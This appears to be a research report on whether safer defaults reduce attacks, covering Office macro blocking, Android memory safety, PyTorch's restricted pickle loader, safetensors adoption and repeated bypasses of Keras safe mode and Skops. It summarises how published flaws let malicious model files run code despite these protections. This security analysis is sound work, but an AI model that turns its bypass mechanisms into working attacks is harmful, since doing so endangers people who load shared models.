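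The two MongoDB counts, 30,000 and 56,000, don't establish a rise, because Shodan and Rapid7 scan differently and Shodan counted only databases without access control. Nobody knows how many MongoDB installations there were in total, so the share left open may have fallen even if the number of open databases grew. The episode is much stronger evidence that unsafe defaults lead to harm than that the new default failed, but it shows that changing a default for new installations can leave tens of thousands of old ones for attackers to find.

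### Office macros and displacement

Companies use macros, which are small programs inside documents, to automate work in Word and Excel. For years, criminals emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded people to click a button that enabled them. In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would disable an old type of Excel macro by default. In February 2022, it announced that Office would also block VBA macros, the more common type, in files from the internet.

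Proofpoint, which sells email security, reports in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, the number of campaigns using Windows shortcut files, which can start a program when someone opens them, rose by 1,675 percent.

The raw numbers in Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) make the percentages easier to judge. Campaigns with VBA macros fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June. Campaigns with shortcut files rose from fewer than 10 to just over 70, and a rise from 4 to 71 would be 1,675 percent. Campaigns with container files, which hold other files, rose from about 70 to almost 200. These figures can't be added up because one campaign can use several kinds of file, but nothing in them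 suggests that the total fell.

Container files became popular with attackers because they can bypass the block. When someone downloads a file, Windows attaches a tag to it called the Mark of the Web, and Office blocks macros in documents that have the tag. If the document arrives inside a disk image or an archive, the container gets the tag but the document may not. When the victim extracts an untagged document, Office treats it as a local file and offers to enable its macros as before. Attackers can also put a shortcut or a program in the container instead of a document.

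Other programs' defaults helped keep this route open. In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, Wixey found that most popular archive programs passed the tag on to extracted files, at least for some file types. The free program 7-Zip added this feature in version 22.00 but left it off by default, so users had to find the option in a menu.

The timing makes it hard to credit the block itself for the fall in macros. According to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022), Microsoft began to roll out the VBA block in spring 2022, withdrew it in early July after customers complained, and restored it later that month. The period Proofpoint measured ends in June, so the entire measured fall came before the block was fully in force. Sherrod DeGrippo, then head of threat research at Proofpoint, told Computer Weekly that attackers had begun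 looking for ways around the block as soon as Microsoft announced it. If she is right, which is plausible, the announcement also gave some protection to people whose copies of Office did not yet have the block.

But the counts are small enough for one gang to affect them. Excel macros surged in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active, and Emotet's activity dropped in April. The other published data are less clear. Wixey, of the security company Sophos, found that detections of common Office files fell between April and September 2022 while those of disk images rose. Detections of ordinary archives barely changed until a spike in September, and he thought it "hard to say" whether archives were replacing macros.

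Attackers continued to adapt. In November 2022 Microsoft fixed part of the weakness that had made disk images attractive to them, and prominent criminal groups then used disk images much less, according to CyberScoop. By then many attackers had already switched to other methods. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the use of web-page attachments to hide malicious files rose sharply from June 2022, peaked in October and picked up again in February, and that several groups had started using PDF attachments by December.

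This is the clearest evidence of displacement in ordinary software, but displacement doesn't necessarily cancel the whole benefit. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* reports that criminals who had relied on one predictable method had to keep testing new ones, and none worked reliably for everyone. Only some of the more sophisticated groups had the time and money to develop new methods, and others copied them weeks or months later. Wixey adds that the replacements often need more steps, which gives defenders more chances to notice the attack. But staff who had learned to distrust macros might not know that a disk image can be dangerous.

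None of these companies published how many computers attackers infected before and after the change, which would settle the question. A count of campaigns treats one that infects nobody the same as one that shuts down a hospital. We can say with confidence only that attackers largely gave up a method they had used for years and that email attacks continued.

### Microsoft's account defaults

In October 2019 Microsoft began switching on a package called security defaults for new business customers. The package makes users set up multifactor authentication and blocks older login methods that don't support it. In May 2022 Microsoft said that more than 30 million organisations had this protection and that they suffered 80 percent fewer compromises than its customers as a whole.

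The comparison is less informative than it sounds because the two groups differ in more than their default settings. Organisations with security defaults were mostly new customers, which are often small. Large companies have more accounts to steal and are more valuable targets. Long-standing customers were also more likely to depend on old email programs that security defaults would have blocked. Organisations that turned the defaults off because of interference with their work left the protected group, and they may have had a higher risk to begin with.

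Security defaults surely caused some of the 80 percent difference, since a stolen password is of little use to an attacker who also needs the victim's phone. To separate their effect from differences between the customers who had them and those who didn't, Microsoft would need to compare similar customers before and after it switched the defaults on. It could have done this in 2022, when it started extending them to existing customers who had never changed their settings. If it had done so in random order, the customers still waiting would have been a fair comparison group.

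### Removing the hazard

Google got stronger results by making dangerous code difficult to write. Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another person's browser, for example by posting a comment that contains code. It occurs when a programmer puts a user's text into a web page without first making it harmless, and a large website has thousands of places where someone could forget to do so. Google built web frameworks that make the text harmless automatically and reject code that tries to insert raw text. Programmers who need an exception have to ask security reviewers. Google reports that these flaws have almost disappeared from the hundreds of applications it has built this way.

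The best numbers come from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Most of its serious flaws used to be memory errors in code written in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory themselves. Around 2019 Google began writing more of the new code in languages that prevent these errors, mainly Java, Kotlin and later Rust, while leaving most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025.

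The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their falling share was not simply the result of people finding more flaws of other kinds. In November 2025 Google reported that it had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. Its older C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million lines.

Rust programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe` to do things the language otherwise forbids, and the one vulnerability was in such a block. Unlike a missing password in Jupyter, this override covers a few lines, which a reviewer can search for, and leaves the rest of the program protected.

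These figures still count flaws, and Google chose what to publish. Attackers can look for remaining errors in the old C and C++ code, which is still on billions of phones. They can also switch to flaws that no programming language prevents, such as a missing permission check, or trick the owner into installing a malicious app. Fewer memory errors probably make Android phones harder to break into, but the figures do not show how many break-ins this has prevented.

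### Why some results are stronger than others

The results are strongest where few people had a reason to undo the protection. Programmers at Google can do nearly all their work without raw text or unsafe memory access. Most notebook users can work with a password, though enough of them turned it off that hundreds of servers were left open. Many MongoDB users had to change the new default to use the database as they needed, and old configuration files could override it even if users did nothing.

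The attackers' alternatives matter just as much. A criminal who emails malicious documents can easily attach a different type of file and still reach the same victims. But someone who scans for open Hadoop servers can't get into a closed one that way, and has to find another open server or learn a more difficult kind of attack. A safer default should therefore prevent more attacks when the route it closes was by far the easiest one.

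Safer defaults do best at reducing open servers and memory errors, which researchers can count fairly well. Successful attacks are harder to count, and the only figure for them, Microsoft's 80 percent, rests on the weakest comparison. Of the four conditions for a default to prevent incidents, ordinary software provides decent evidence on upgrades and overrides, and some on bypass. On displacement, the macro data show that attackers moved to other methods, but not how many victims they found that way.

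## What did safer model loading in PyTorch achieve?

PyTorch's new default stops the ordinary kind of malicious model file, and most popular models that still use pickle can load under it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files and found that about 85 percent contained nothing the restricted loader would refuse. The other 15 percent matter disproportionately, because the makers of at least one popular library switched the protection off so that such models would load. Pickle files remain common, although a safer format has existed since 2022.

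### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. When Python loads the file, a simple interpreter follows the instructions in order and keeps its working data on a stack, where it adds and removes items at the top. Most instructions do routine work, such as putting a number on the stack or grouping items into a list. The format is dangerous because one kind of instruction imports a function that the file names, and another kind calls that function.

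The table follows a harmless file that calculates the square root of 16.

| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `math sqrt` | imports Python's square-root function | sqrt |
| BININT1 `16` | adds the number 16 | sqrt, 16 |
| TUPLE1 | wraps the number as a set of arguments | sqrt, (16) |
| REDUCE | calls the function with those arguments | 4.0 |
| STOP | returns the top item as the loaded object | empty |

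The person who loads this file gets the number 4.0 and may never notice that Python calculated it instead of reading it from the disk. The format lets the first instruction name any function, so an attacker can choose one that runs system commands. The command then runs during loading, before the victim has used the model.

Pickle imports and calls functions because some objects, such as a tensor whose numbers are in a separate file, need a function to rebuild them. The programmer can give the object's class a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file when it saves the object, and calls the function when it loads the object. Kellas and colleagues explain that this lets pickle save almost anything in Python. They add that people have publicised the danger since 2011.

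According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), `torch.save` writes a checkpoint as a ZIP archive in which one file, `data.pkl`, describes the saved objects and a folder holds the numbers. The numbers usually take up nearly all the space and can't run code. The loader needs only a few functions to put them back together, so PyTorch's developers could forbid the rest.

### A restricted reader and a format without instructions

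With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch reads the same pickle files with a different interpreter. This interpreter imports nothing while loading and has an allowlist of the functions and classes needed for ordinary tensors and a few basic types. If a file refers to anything not on the list, loading stops with an error. The square-root file is harmless, but it would fail at the first step because `sqrt` isn't on the list. The interpreter doesn't have to detect attacks, so finding an obscure function that security scanners have overlooked doesn't help an attacker.

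The allowlist suits checkpoints that contain a state dict, a plain table of a network's weights, which PyTorch's developers recommend saving. Checkpoints that contain a whole network object fail to load, and many that contain customised tensors or arrays from NumPy, a numerical library, also fail.

A user who gets the error can work around it in two ways. Setting `weights_only=False` removes the protection for that file. Adding the function named in the error to the allowlist makes a single exception and keeps the rest of the protection, much like the small `unsafe` blocks in Android's Rust code. The second option is clearly better, but PyTorch's error message lists the first one first and says it "will likely succeed". The message also includes a warning to use either option only if the user trusts the source of the file.

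PyTorch acknowledges that the restricted reader does not stop a file from crashing the program or using up the machine's resources, and that the reader itself may contain memory errors. Even a file that loads cleanly can hold values that cause a memory error later, for example if a user's code treats some of the loaded numbers as positions in memory without checking that they are in range.

Safetensors avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions to carry out. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) explains that a file begins with a number giving the length of the header, which lists the name and data type of each tensor in plain text. The rest of the file is raw numbers. Someone can still put bad numbers in the file, but to run a command they would have to find a bug in the program that reads it.

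Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, which wanted to adopt the format, paid the security firm Trail of Bits to look for such bugs. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find imprecise wording in the specification and missing checks that allowed polyglots, files that are valid in more than one format. A polyglot can be dangerous because a scanner may read it as harmless tensors while another program reads it as something else. The developers fixed both problems. EleutherAI concedes that no audit can prove the absence of flaws, but they are less likely than in a pickle reader because the format is simple and its main library is written in Rust.

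### From option to default

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022, and PyTorch 1.13 added `weights_only` later that autumn, switched off by default. From version 2.4, `torch.load` warned users that the default would change. On 4 November 2024, mikaylagawarecki announced that the test builds, which developers use to try out coming versions, now used the safe setting by default. Ordinary users got it with version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, which PyTorch (2025) described as including "an important security improvement measure". Kellas and colleagues date version 2.6 to November 2024, but only the test builds changed then.

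The announcement cited the ByteDance intern's sabotage of training runs as a recent example of the danger. That case shows a weakness in telling people to load only files they trust, because the attacker worked at the company and colleagues had good reason to trust the checkpoints. A restricted loader would have applied the same limits to those checkpoints as to any other file, provided nobody had switched it off for in-house models.

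PyTorch made `weights_only` the default more than two years after introducing it as an option. Its developers can change a default much faster when less is at stake for users. PyTorch (2026) reports that a rewritten system for exchanging data between GPUs was an opt-in preview in version 2.14 and became the default in 2.15, with an option to return to the old system. That change did not affect saved files, whereas `weights_only` made some of them fail to load. The long warning period gave model authors time to change how they saved their models, but users who did not turn on the option stayed unprotected until the default changed.

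PyTorch later changed a related default in `torch.hub.load`, which downloads a model from a code repository and runs the code that comes with it. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0* release notes, the function used to run code from an unfamiliar repository after only printing a warning, but since version 2.11 the user must confirm first. This protection is weaker than the restricted reader because a person who wants the model will usually confirm, and the code then runs without restriction.

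### How many models work under the safe setting?

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, in repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The number of such repositories grew from 2,296 at the first count to 16,661 at the last, in March 2025, when 44.9 percent contained a pickle file. At least a fifth contained pickle files and no copy in a safer format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

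The roughly 400 million monthly downloads from repositories with only pickle files are a better measure of exposure than the total of more than 2.1 billion for all repositories containing pickle files. About 1.7 billion of that total came from repositories that also had a safetensors copy, and the figures don't show which file people loaded. Hugging Face's widely used transformers library picks the safetensors file when there is a choice. Some of the pickle files also don't contain a model. For instance, fine-tuned versions of recent language models may come with safe weights and an extra pickle file that records the training settings.

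To find out how many of these models the new default would block, the researchers tried to analyse the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and succeeded with 1,426. Without running the files, they listed the functions and classes each one referenced and compared them with PyTorch's allowlist. In 219 repositories, or 15.4 percent, at least one file referenced something that wasn't on the list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the study, roughly a fifth of the pickle-only total.

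So someone who upgrades PyTorch gets the protection and can still load most pickle-only models with `torch.load` as before. The study provides less evidence about how many people have the protection, because it didn't measure which version of PyTorch they were using or what setting their programs passed. The March 2025 count also came only two months after version 2.6. Since that count, library authors may have changed their files, and PyTorch's developers may have extended the allowlist.

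### When a library makes the choice

Many people load models through a library built on PyTorch instead of calling `torch.load` themselves, so the library's maintainers decide how to load the file. The clearest example is Flair, a library for analysing text. One of its models, `ner-english-fast`, finds names of people and places in English sentences and has had more than a million downloads. The documented way to load it is with a Flair function. The model needs classes that aren't on PyTorch's allowlist, so Flair's maintainers wrote `weights_only=False` into that function.

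A flair user can therefore install the newest PyTorch, leave every setting alone and still load pickle files without protection. The user hasn't chosen this risk and probably doesn't know about it. Kellas and colleagues attribute such overrides to convenience and pressure from users whose models had stopped loading.

Hugging Face's scanner is little help to flair users. It marks some of the functions in `ner-english-fast` as suspicious, although the researchers found the model harmless after going through the file's operations by hand and checking each one against flair's source code. Few users will do that, and people who see the warning on a model that works may learn to ignore it.

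An organisation can override its libraries by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which makes PyTorch always use the restricted reader, even where a library's code specifies the unrestricted one. The corresponding variable for switching protection off affects only calls that leave the setting unspecified. Forcing the safe setting is sensible for a company that doesn't need the models that would then fail to load, such as flair's.

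### Can a better allowlist remove the reason to switch it off?

PyTorch has one allowlist for everybody, which has to be short because any function on it is available to every file. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to give each library its own list. They reasoned that a harmless model from the flair library, for example, should need only the functions that rebuild flair's objects, and that flair's source code shows which functions those are.

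PickleBall starts with the class of model that the library is supposed to load. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall records the function that the method returns. Otherwise it records the class itself, then examines the types of data the class contains and its subclasses. It repeats this for each new class it finds until none are left. This produces two lists, one of what a file may import and a shorter one of what it may call.

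At loading time, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces both lists. If a file imports something forbidden, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This allows for mistakes in the analysis, because some saved models contain leftovers from training, such as optimiser details, that aren't needed to run the model.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. They also tested `weights_only` and two scanners. ModelScan reads a file and compares its functions with a denylist, while ModelTracer loads the file and monitors it for suspicious system activity.

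| Tool | Malicious files stopped or flagged (of 84) | Harmless models refused or flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
| `weights_only` | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

The results fit Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for listing what is permitted. Both allowlists refused every malicious file, and their mistakes were visible because each one blocked a harmless model. The scanners were less disruptive but missed attacks. ModelScan missed five malicious files because they used functions that weren't on its blocklist.

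PickleBall loaded 79.8 percent of the harmless models, against 62.3 percent for `weights_only`. The `weights_only` figure is much lower than the 85 percent in the survey of repositories because the researchers picked libraries that add their own classes to PyTorch's. All 95 harmless models that `weights_only` refused came from four of the sixteen libraries: flair, the speech library PyAnnote, and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. If the maintainers of those four saved their models differently, or supplied a short list of exceptions, most of these refusals would disappear.

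PickleBall loaded 17 of flair's 18 models but only 15 of the 51 models from the newer version of YOLO. Most of the YOLO failures occurred because the files and the source code used different names for the same classes. The researchers also had to adjust the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it. Speed is not an obstacle, since building a list took a median of 14 seconds and enforcing it slowed loading by about 2 percent.

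The perfect score against malicious files is less impressive than it looks because none of the 84 files was designed to beat an allowlist. Existing scanners had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to fool scanners. PickleBall allowed about 61 functions to run for nearly every library, while the harmless models called between 2 and 11. An attacker might be able to combine allowed functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack in 2025, but they left open whether one was possible against PickleBall or `weights_only`.

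Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) describe a later attack in *ShadowPickle*. One version tampers with a Python module that the allowlist trusts, so that a permitted name leads to the attacker's code. They report that this version got past PyTorch's restricted reader and had an evasion rate of 63 percent across the ten scanners they tested. They used PickleBall's malicious models as a benchmark for comparison. PickleBall also checks functions by name, but its designers assumed that attackers could not alter library code, so they did not claim to stop this kind of attack. The remedy is to check that trusted modules have not been altered, which an allowlist of names cannot do.

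### Flaws in the restricted reader

The best-known bypass is CVE-2025-32434, the April 2025 flaw that let a file run commands despite `weights_only=True`. `torch.load` can also open files in TorchScript, a separate PyTorch format for saving whole programs. When it recognised a TorchScript file, it passed the file to a different loader, which didn't apply the allowlist.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 and lists every version before 2.6.0 as affected. Version 2.6 was not affected because its developers had blocked the TorchScript route before releasing it in January, almost three months before the advisory appeared. No official release had both this flaw and the new default.

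The flaw therefore affected careful users most. Someone on version 2.5 who had read the warnings and set `weights_only=True` wrongly believed that a stranger's file was safe to open. Users who had kept the old default were no worse off, since any malicious pickle file could already run commands on their machines. The only full fix was to upgrade, which is hard for teams whose other software depends on an old version. Some developers asked whether they could apply the fix to version 2.1.2 instead.

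The next serious flaw did affect people who relied on the default. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory through the restricted reader in versions before 2.10.0, which might let an attacker run code. These include releases 2.6 to 2.9, in which the safe setting was on by default. When CISA assessed the flaw in January 2026, it recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. Exploiting a memory error also takes far more skill than naming a dangerous function in a pickle file. Even with this flaw, users were much safer than under the old default.

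Such repairs reach users slowly. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists the PyTorch packages as vulnerable in two releases of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. The older release has PyTorch 1.13.1, which offers `weights_only` but leaves it off by default. The newer one has 2.6.0, which turns it on by default but has the memory flaw. Many people install PyTorch from other sources, but those who rely on Debian's packages can be years behind.

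### Why the old files remain

A safer loader doesn't reduce the number of pickle files in circulation. Model authors have to do that by saving new models in another format and converting the old ones. Casey and colleagues studied conversion in 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that dated from before safetensors and were still active in 2024. Of the 418 changes they found that added a safetensors file, 95.7 percent came from a Hugging Face tool that converts a model automatically and sends the result to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore.

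Most owners ignored the tool's pull requests. It had sent them to 35,094 repositories across the site, and 83.5 percent were still open when the researchers looked. Owners had accepted only 13.9 percent, although the rate rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024. Hugging Face's staff accepted 93 percent of the pull requests to their own repositories.

Owners may leave a proposal open without objecting to safetensors. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many owners received a proposal they hadn't requested, and some had probably stopped maintaining the model. Only 27 pull requests had at least two comments from human developers. In those discussions, owners mostly wanted to check that the converted model still worked. Some reported corrupted files, models that failed to load and worse results after conversion. One technical cause for concern is that PyTorch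 and safetensors differ in how they handle tied weights, which are weights that two parts of a network share.

Not everyone converted to safetensors mainly for security. One developer wrote that the point was less the precaution than the much faster loading. EleutherAI reported that files loaded about a hundred times faster on an ordinary processor. The speed probably helped adoption a lot, because users benefit from it every day but see the benefit of safer files only if someone attacks.

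In 98.7 percent of the repositories that had adopted safetensors (394 in all), the owners kept the original PyTorch file after converting the model. Keeping it avoids breaking older programs that expect it, but also leaves a pickle file that someone can load by mistake, or that an attacker with access to the repository can replace while leaving the safe copy unchanged.

The conversion service had the weakness it was meant to remove. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that they could hijack it because it used `torch.load` to open submitted models. Hugging Face then released a new version. Casey and colleagues suggest this may explain why 131 conversions in their sample took place on one day that March, though they found no firm evidence.

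This study describes old repositories and can't show how developers save new models. The evidence on new models is more encouraging. The makers of major language models such as Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released them as safetensors files. In April 2026, Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) described safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its site, "used by tens of thousands of models". That figure isn't a market share, and it can hardly be a full count because the site has more than 2.5 million models. In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues still called pickle the most popular format, but they cited Kellas and colleagues, so their statement rests on the March 2025 data, which still provide the most recent detailed shares.

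### PyTorch and safetensors in 2026

On 8 April 2026, safetensors became a project of the PyTorch Foundation, the non-profit that also hosts PyTorch. Hugging Face handed over the trademark and code repository, but the two main developers continued to lead the project. In the announcement (PyTorch Foundation, 2026), Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face called the move a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default".

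The move changed who governs safetensors, but not how PyTorch saves models by default. PyTorch had already added safetensors support to its tools for saving very large models across many machines, which it listed as a highlight of version 2.8. For ordinary saving, Hugging Face said only that it was working with PyTorch's developers so that safetensors "may be used" in the core framework. PyTorch's documentation from May 2026 still describes pickle as the default for `torch.save`.

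The main changes PyTorch announced for version 2.15 in October did not include a new file format. On 4 December, Simpson (2026) listed safetensors among the foundation's projects in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* and expected PyTorch 2.16 before the end of the year.

PyTorch therefore has a safe default for loading, but `torch.save` still produces pickle files by default. If a file contains only a state dict, other people can open it safely with a current version of PyTorch. If it contains a whole network object, they will get an error and have to decide whether to switch the protection off. A safer default for `torch.save` would gradually reduce the number of people who face that choice, but it would not affect existing pickle files.

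## Can a setting labelled "safe" be trusted?

Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, has had a `safe_mode` setting, on by default, since 2023. It stops the simplest way of hiding code in a model file, but researchers keep finding ways around it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways around it in Keras and three more bypasses in Skops, a tool with similar aims. Other people found more in late 2025 and 2026. Leaving `safe_mode` on is safer than switching it off, but it doesn't make a stranger's model safe to open.

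### How a description of a model can run code

PyTorch's restricted reader loads little more than numbers, so the user has to get the network's structure from somewhere else. Keras instead stores everything needed to rebuild the model in a single `.keras` file, a ZIP archive containing the weights and a `config.json` file that describes the network layer by layer. JSON is a plain-text data format with no instructions to carry out, so it looks much safer than pickle.

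The danger comes from the loader importing and calling what the description names. The entry for an ordinary layer might give the class `Dense`, the module `keras.layers` and a size of 64. The loader imports the module, finds the class and calls it with the number 64. Loading a pickle file also involves importing something by name and calling it. If the loader accepts any name, an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the file format alone can't make loading secure, because the risk depends on what the loader can import and call.

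Keras also has Lambda layers, which let a programmer turn any short piece of Python into a layer. When Keras saves one, it writes the compiled code into the file. A malicious Lambda layer is the easiest attack, and the one safe mode was designed to stop. Setting `safe_mode=True` prevents Keras from rebuilding the code. The documentation described the setting only as a way to disallow "unsafe lambda deserialization", but the name suggests much broader protection.

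### Three ways around safe mode

CVE-2025-1550 was the first CVE for a weakness in Keras's safe mode. The loader barely checked which functions were named in `config.json`, so an attacker could name one from outside Keras and have it run during loading, without using a Lambda layer. Keras 3.9, released in March 2025, introduced an allowlist of trusted modules, most of them parts of Keras itself.

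The allowlist was too coarse because Keras's own modules contain functions that were never meant to be layers, including one that turns safe mode off. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name instead of containing its own code, and Digregorio and colleagues used this to turn safe mode off while the file was loading. The file could then load a second model with no protection. This flaw is CVE-2025-9906. A researcher at the security company JFrog had independently reported a related problem, in which a file used Keras's own functions to download other files.

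According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025), the flaw affected Keras versions from 3.0.0 until 3.11.0. The fix requires anything a file fetches from a trusted module to belong to a class that Keras is designed to save and load. The developers also put several of the abused functions on a denylist.

CVE-2025-9905 was easy to exploit. Keras still opens models in an older format, HDF5, whose files usually end in `.h5`, but it never passed the `safe_mode=True` setting to the code that read them. An ordinary malicious Lambda layer therefore ran as if safe mode were off, and Keras did not warn the user that the setting had no effect.

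The documentation said that the setting applied only to the newer format, but few people seem to have understood this. In the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the person who reported the flaw says that they asked several colleagues, all security researchers, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The reporter proposed an error message for old files, but the Keras team went further and made safe mode work on them in version 3.11.3.

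Until then, an attacker could bypass safe mode completely, without any of the cleverer methods, by persuading a victim to open an `.h5` file instead of a `.keras` file.

These fixes helped only people who upgraded. Digregorio and colleagues looked at downloads in the three weeks after Keras 3.9.0 came out. It was the most downloaded version, but the next two were 2.15.0, with 1.1 million downloads, and 2.13.1, with 900,000, both from 2023. Automated systems account for many downloads, so these aren't counts of people, but they do suggest that much of the software built on Keras still used much older versions.

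### Similar flaws in Skops

Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a safer way to share models made with scikit-learn, a library for more traditional machine learning. Like Keras, it describes a model in JSON. It also lists any unfamiliar types in a file and refuses to load the file until the user approves them. Digregorio and colleagues found two cases in which the name that Skops checked was not the one it used, so a user who approved something harmless could load something dangerous. Version 0.12.0 made the names match and showed users more of what they were approving. The remaining flaw was in a feature that writes documentation for a model. If a file wasn't a valid ZIP archive, the feature opened it without warning using joblib, a tool based on pickle, whatever the file was called. Since version 0.13.0, users have had to allow this explicitly.

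### Is safe mode a security boundary?

Software makers call a protection a security boundary if they commit to keeping attackers from crossing it and to fixing it when someone does. Google's open-source security team, which handles reports for Keras and other projects connected with the company, accepted the first two Keras reports but marked the HDF5 one "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In messages that Digregorio and colleagues quote, the team said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and that the name was "maybe a poor name". Its panel had changed its mind after the flaw that let a file turn safe mode off.

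The team argued that "models are code", and that opening a stranger's model is like running a stranger's program. In their view, Python gives a file too many ways to reach something dangerous, and fixing one leaves others open. They thought that users should get models from people they trust, or open them on an isolated machine where malicious code can do little harm, and that promising more protection would encourage users to skip these precautions.

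Google's team added that it didn't speak for the Keras developers, who might disagree. When Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 flaw to the developers directly, the developers accepted the report and fixed the flaw. The fix makes sense even if Google is right that safe mode will never be complete, because many people will open strangers' models without an isolated machine, and they are better off if the easiest attack fails. Although its own team had declined to treat the flaw as one to fix, Google also assigned it a CVE identifier and a severity score of 7.3, so other users could learn about it.

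Google's pessimism is justified for formats that can rebuild almost any Python object, but not for every way of sharing a model. ONNX, a format that many frameworks can export to, describes a model using a limited set of mathematical operations, and a file can't simply name a Python function. This makes ONNX less flexible. Many scikit-learn models have no ONNX version, and scikit-learn's developers recommend the format only for running finished models. XGBoost, a library that combines many decision trees, can store its models as plain JSON because they all have the same basic structure and the library already contains the code for them. Keras models don't share a fixed structure because users invent new kinds of layer.

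### Did the repairs hold?

The security company HiddenLayer (2025) reported the next bypass to the Keras team on 30 July 2025. The fix was ready two weeks later, but the public didn't learn of the flaw until 17 October. The flaw involved `TorchModuleWrapper`, a class that lets a PyTorch network act as a Keras layer. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-49655 Detail*, a file containing this class could run code even with safe mode on in Keras versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2. Users who upgraded to 3.11.0 to fix CVE-2025-9906 were therefore exposed to this new flaw.

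A similar gap came to light in 2026. The Keras layer `TFSMLayer` loads models in TensorFlow's own format, which TensorFlow's developers warn is unsafe for untrusted files. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462*, Keras loaded these models even with `safe_mode=True`, so an attacker's code could run when the victim used the model. NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2* reports that, since version 3.13.2, Keras has refused to load this layer unless the user turns the protection off.

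Another flaw involved Keras's safe mode, which can be on, off or unset internally. The main loading function turns it on, but functions that copy a model or rebuild a single layer could leave it unset, and the check on Lambda layers treated unset as off. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 8.8. The security company Corgea compared the source code before and after the repair and found that Keras 3.15.0 treats everything except an explicit "off" as on. Keras would have done this from the start if it had followed Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle.

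`TorchModuleWrapper` had the same fault. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3634* (2026), the class called `torch.load` with `weights_only=False` and relied on safe mode to prevent abuse, so it was unprotected when safe mode was unset. Like Flair, Keras overrode PyTorch's default without users choosing this. Keras 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 fixed both flaws.

Safe mode also never covered how Keras reads weights. An HDF5 file can contain links to other files, so a malicious model could make Keras copy data from the victim's disk into the model's weights. The attacker could recover the data if the victim later shared the model or let others query it. Version 3.13.2 blocked these links but not virtual datasets, a related feature that can also refer to other files. According to NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2*, a later update to the older 3.12 series blocked both and applied the checks to old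 `.h5` files too.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one advisory for 2024, seven for 2025 and eleven for 2026, excluding duplicates. Some of these flaws only crash the program, but at least three from 2026 let an attacker run code. Closer scrutiny probably explains much of the increase. The *keras-team / keras* page on huntr, a site that pays for vulnerability reports, records a $900 reward for the `TFSMLayer` flaw and many duplicate reports about Lambda layers.

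The record since Google's decision supports both sides. New bypasses kept appearing, as Google expected, but the Keras team fixed them. Some of the later flaws also work only if the victim's program calls particular functions, whereas in 2025 any malicious `.h5` file was enough.

Protections in other libraries have failed in similar ways. Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which runs image generators, has a safeguard against running custom code from a model's repository. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loads it. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (CERT/CC, 2026) describes a milder case. Transformers saved a stranger's code to the user's disk before asking for consent, but still asked before running it.

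### When a scanner's label is wrong

Hugging Face checks uploaded files with several scanners and shows users a combined label. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested these scanners by uploading their own malicious files several weeks after the flaws became public. They did not try to disguise the attacks. They also uploaded some simpler Keras models, including harmless ones, for comparison.

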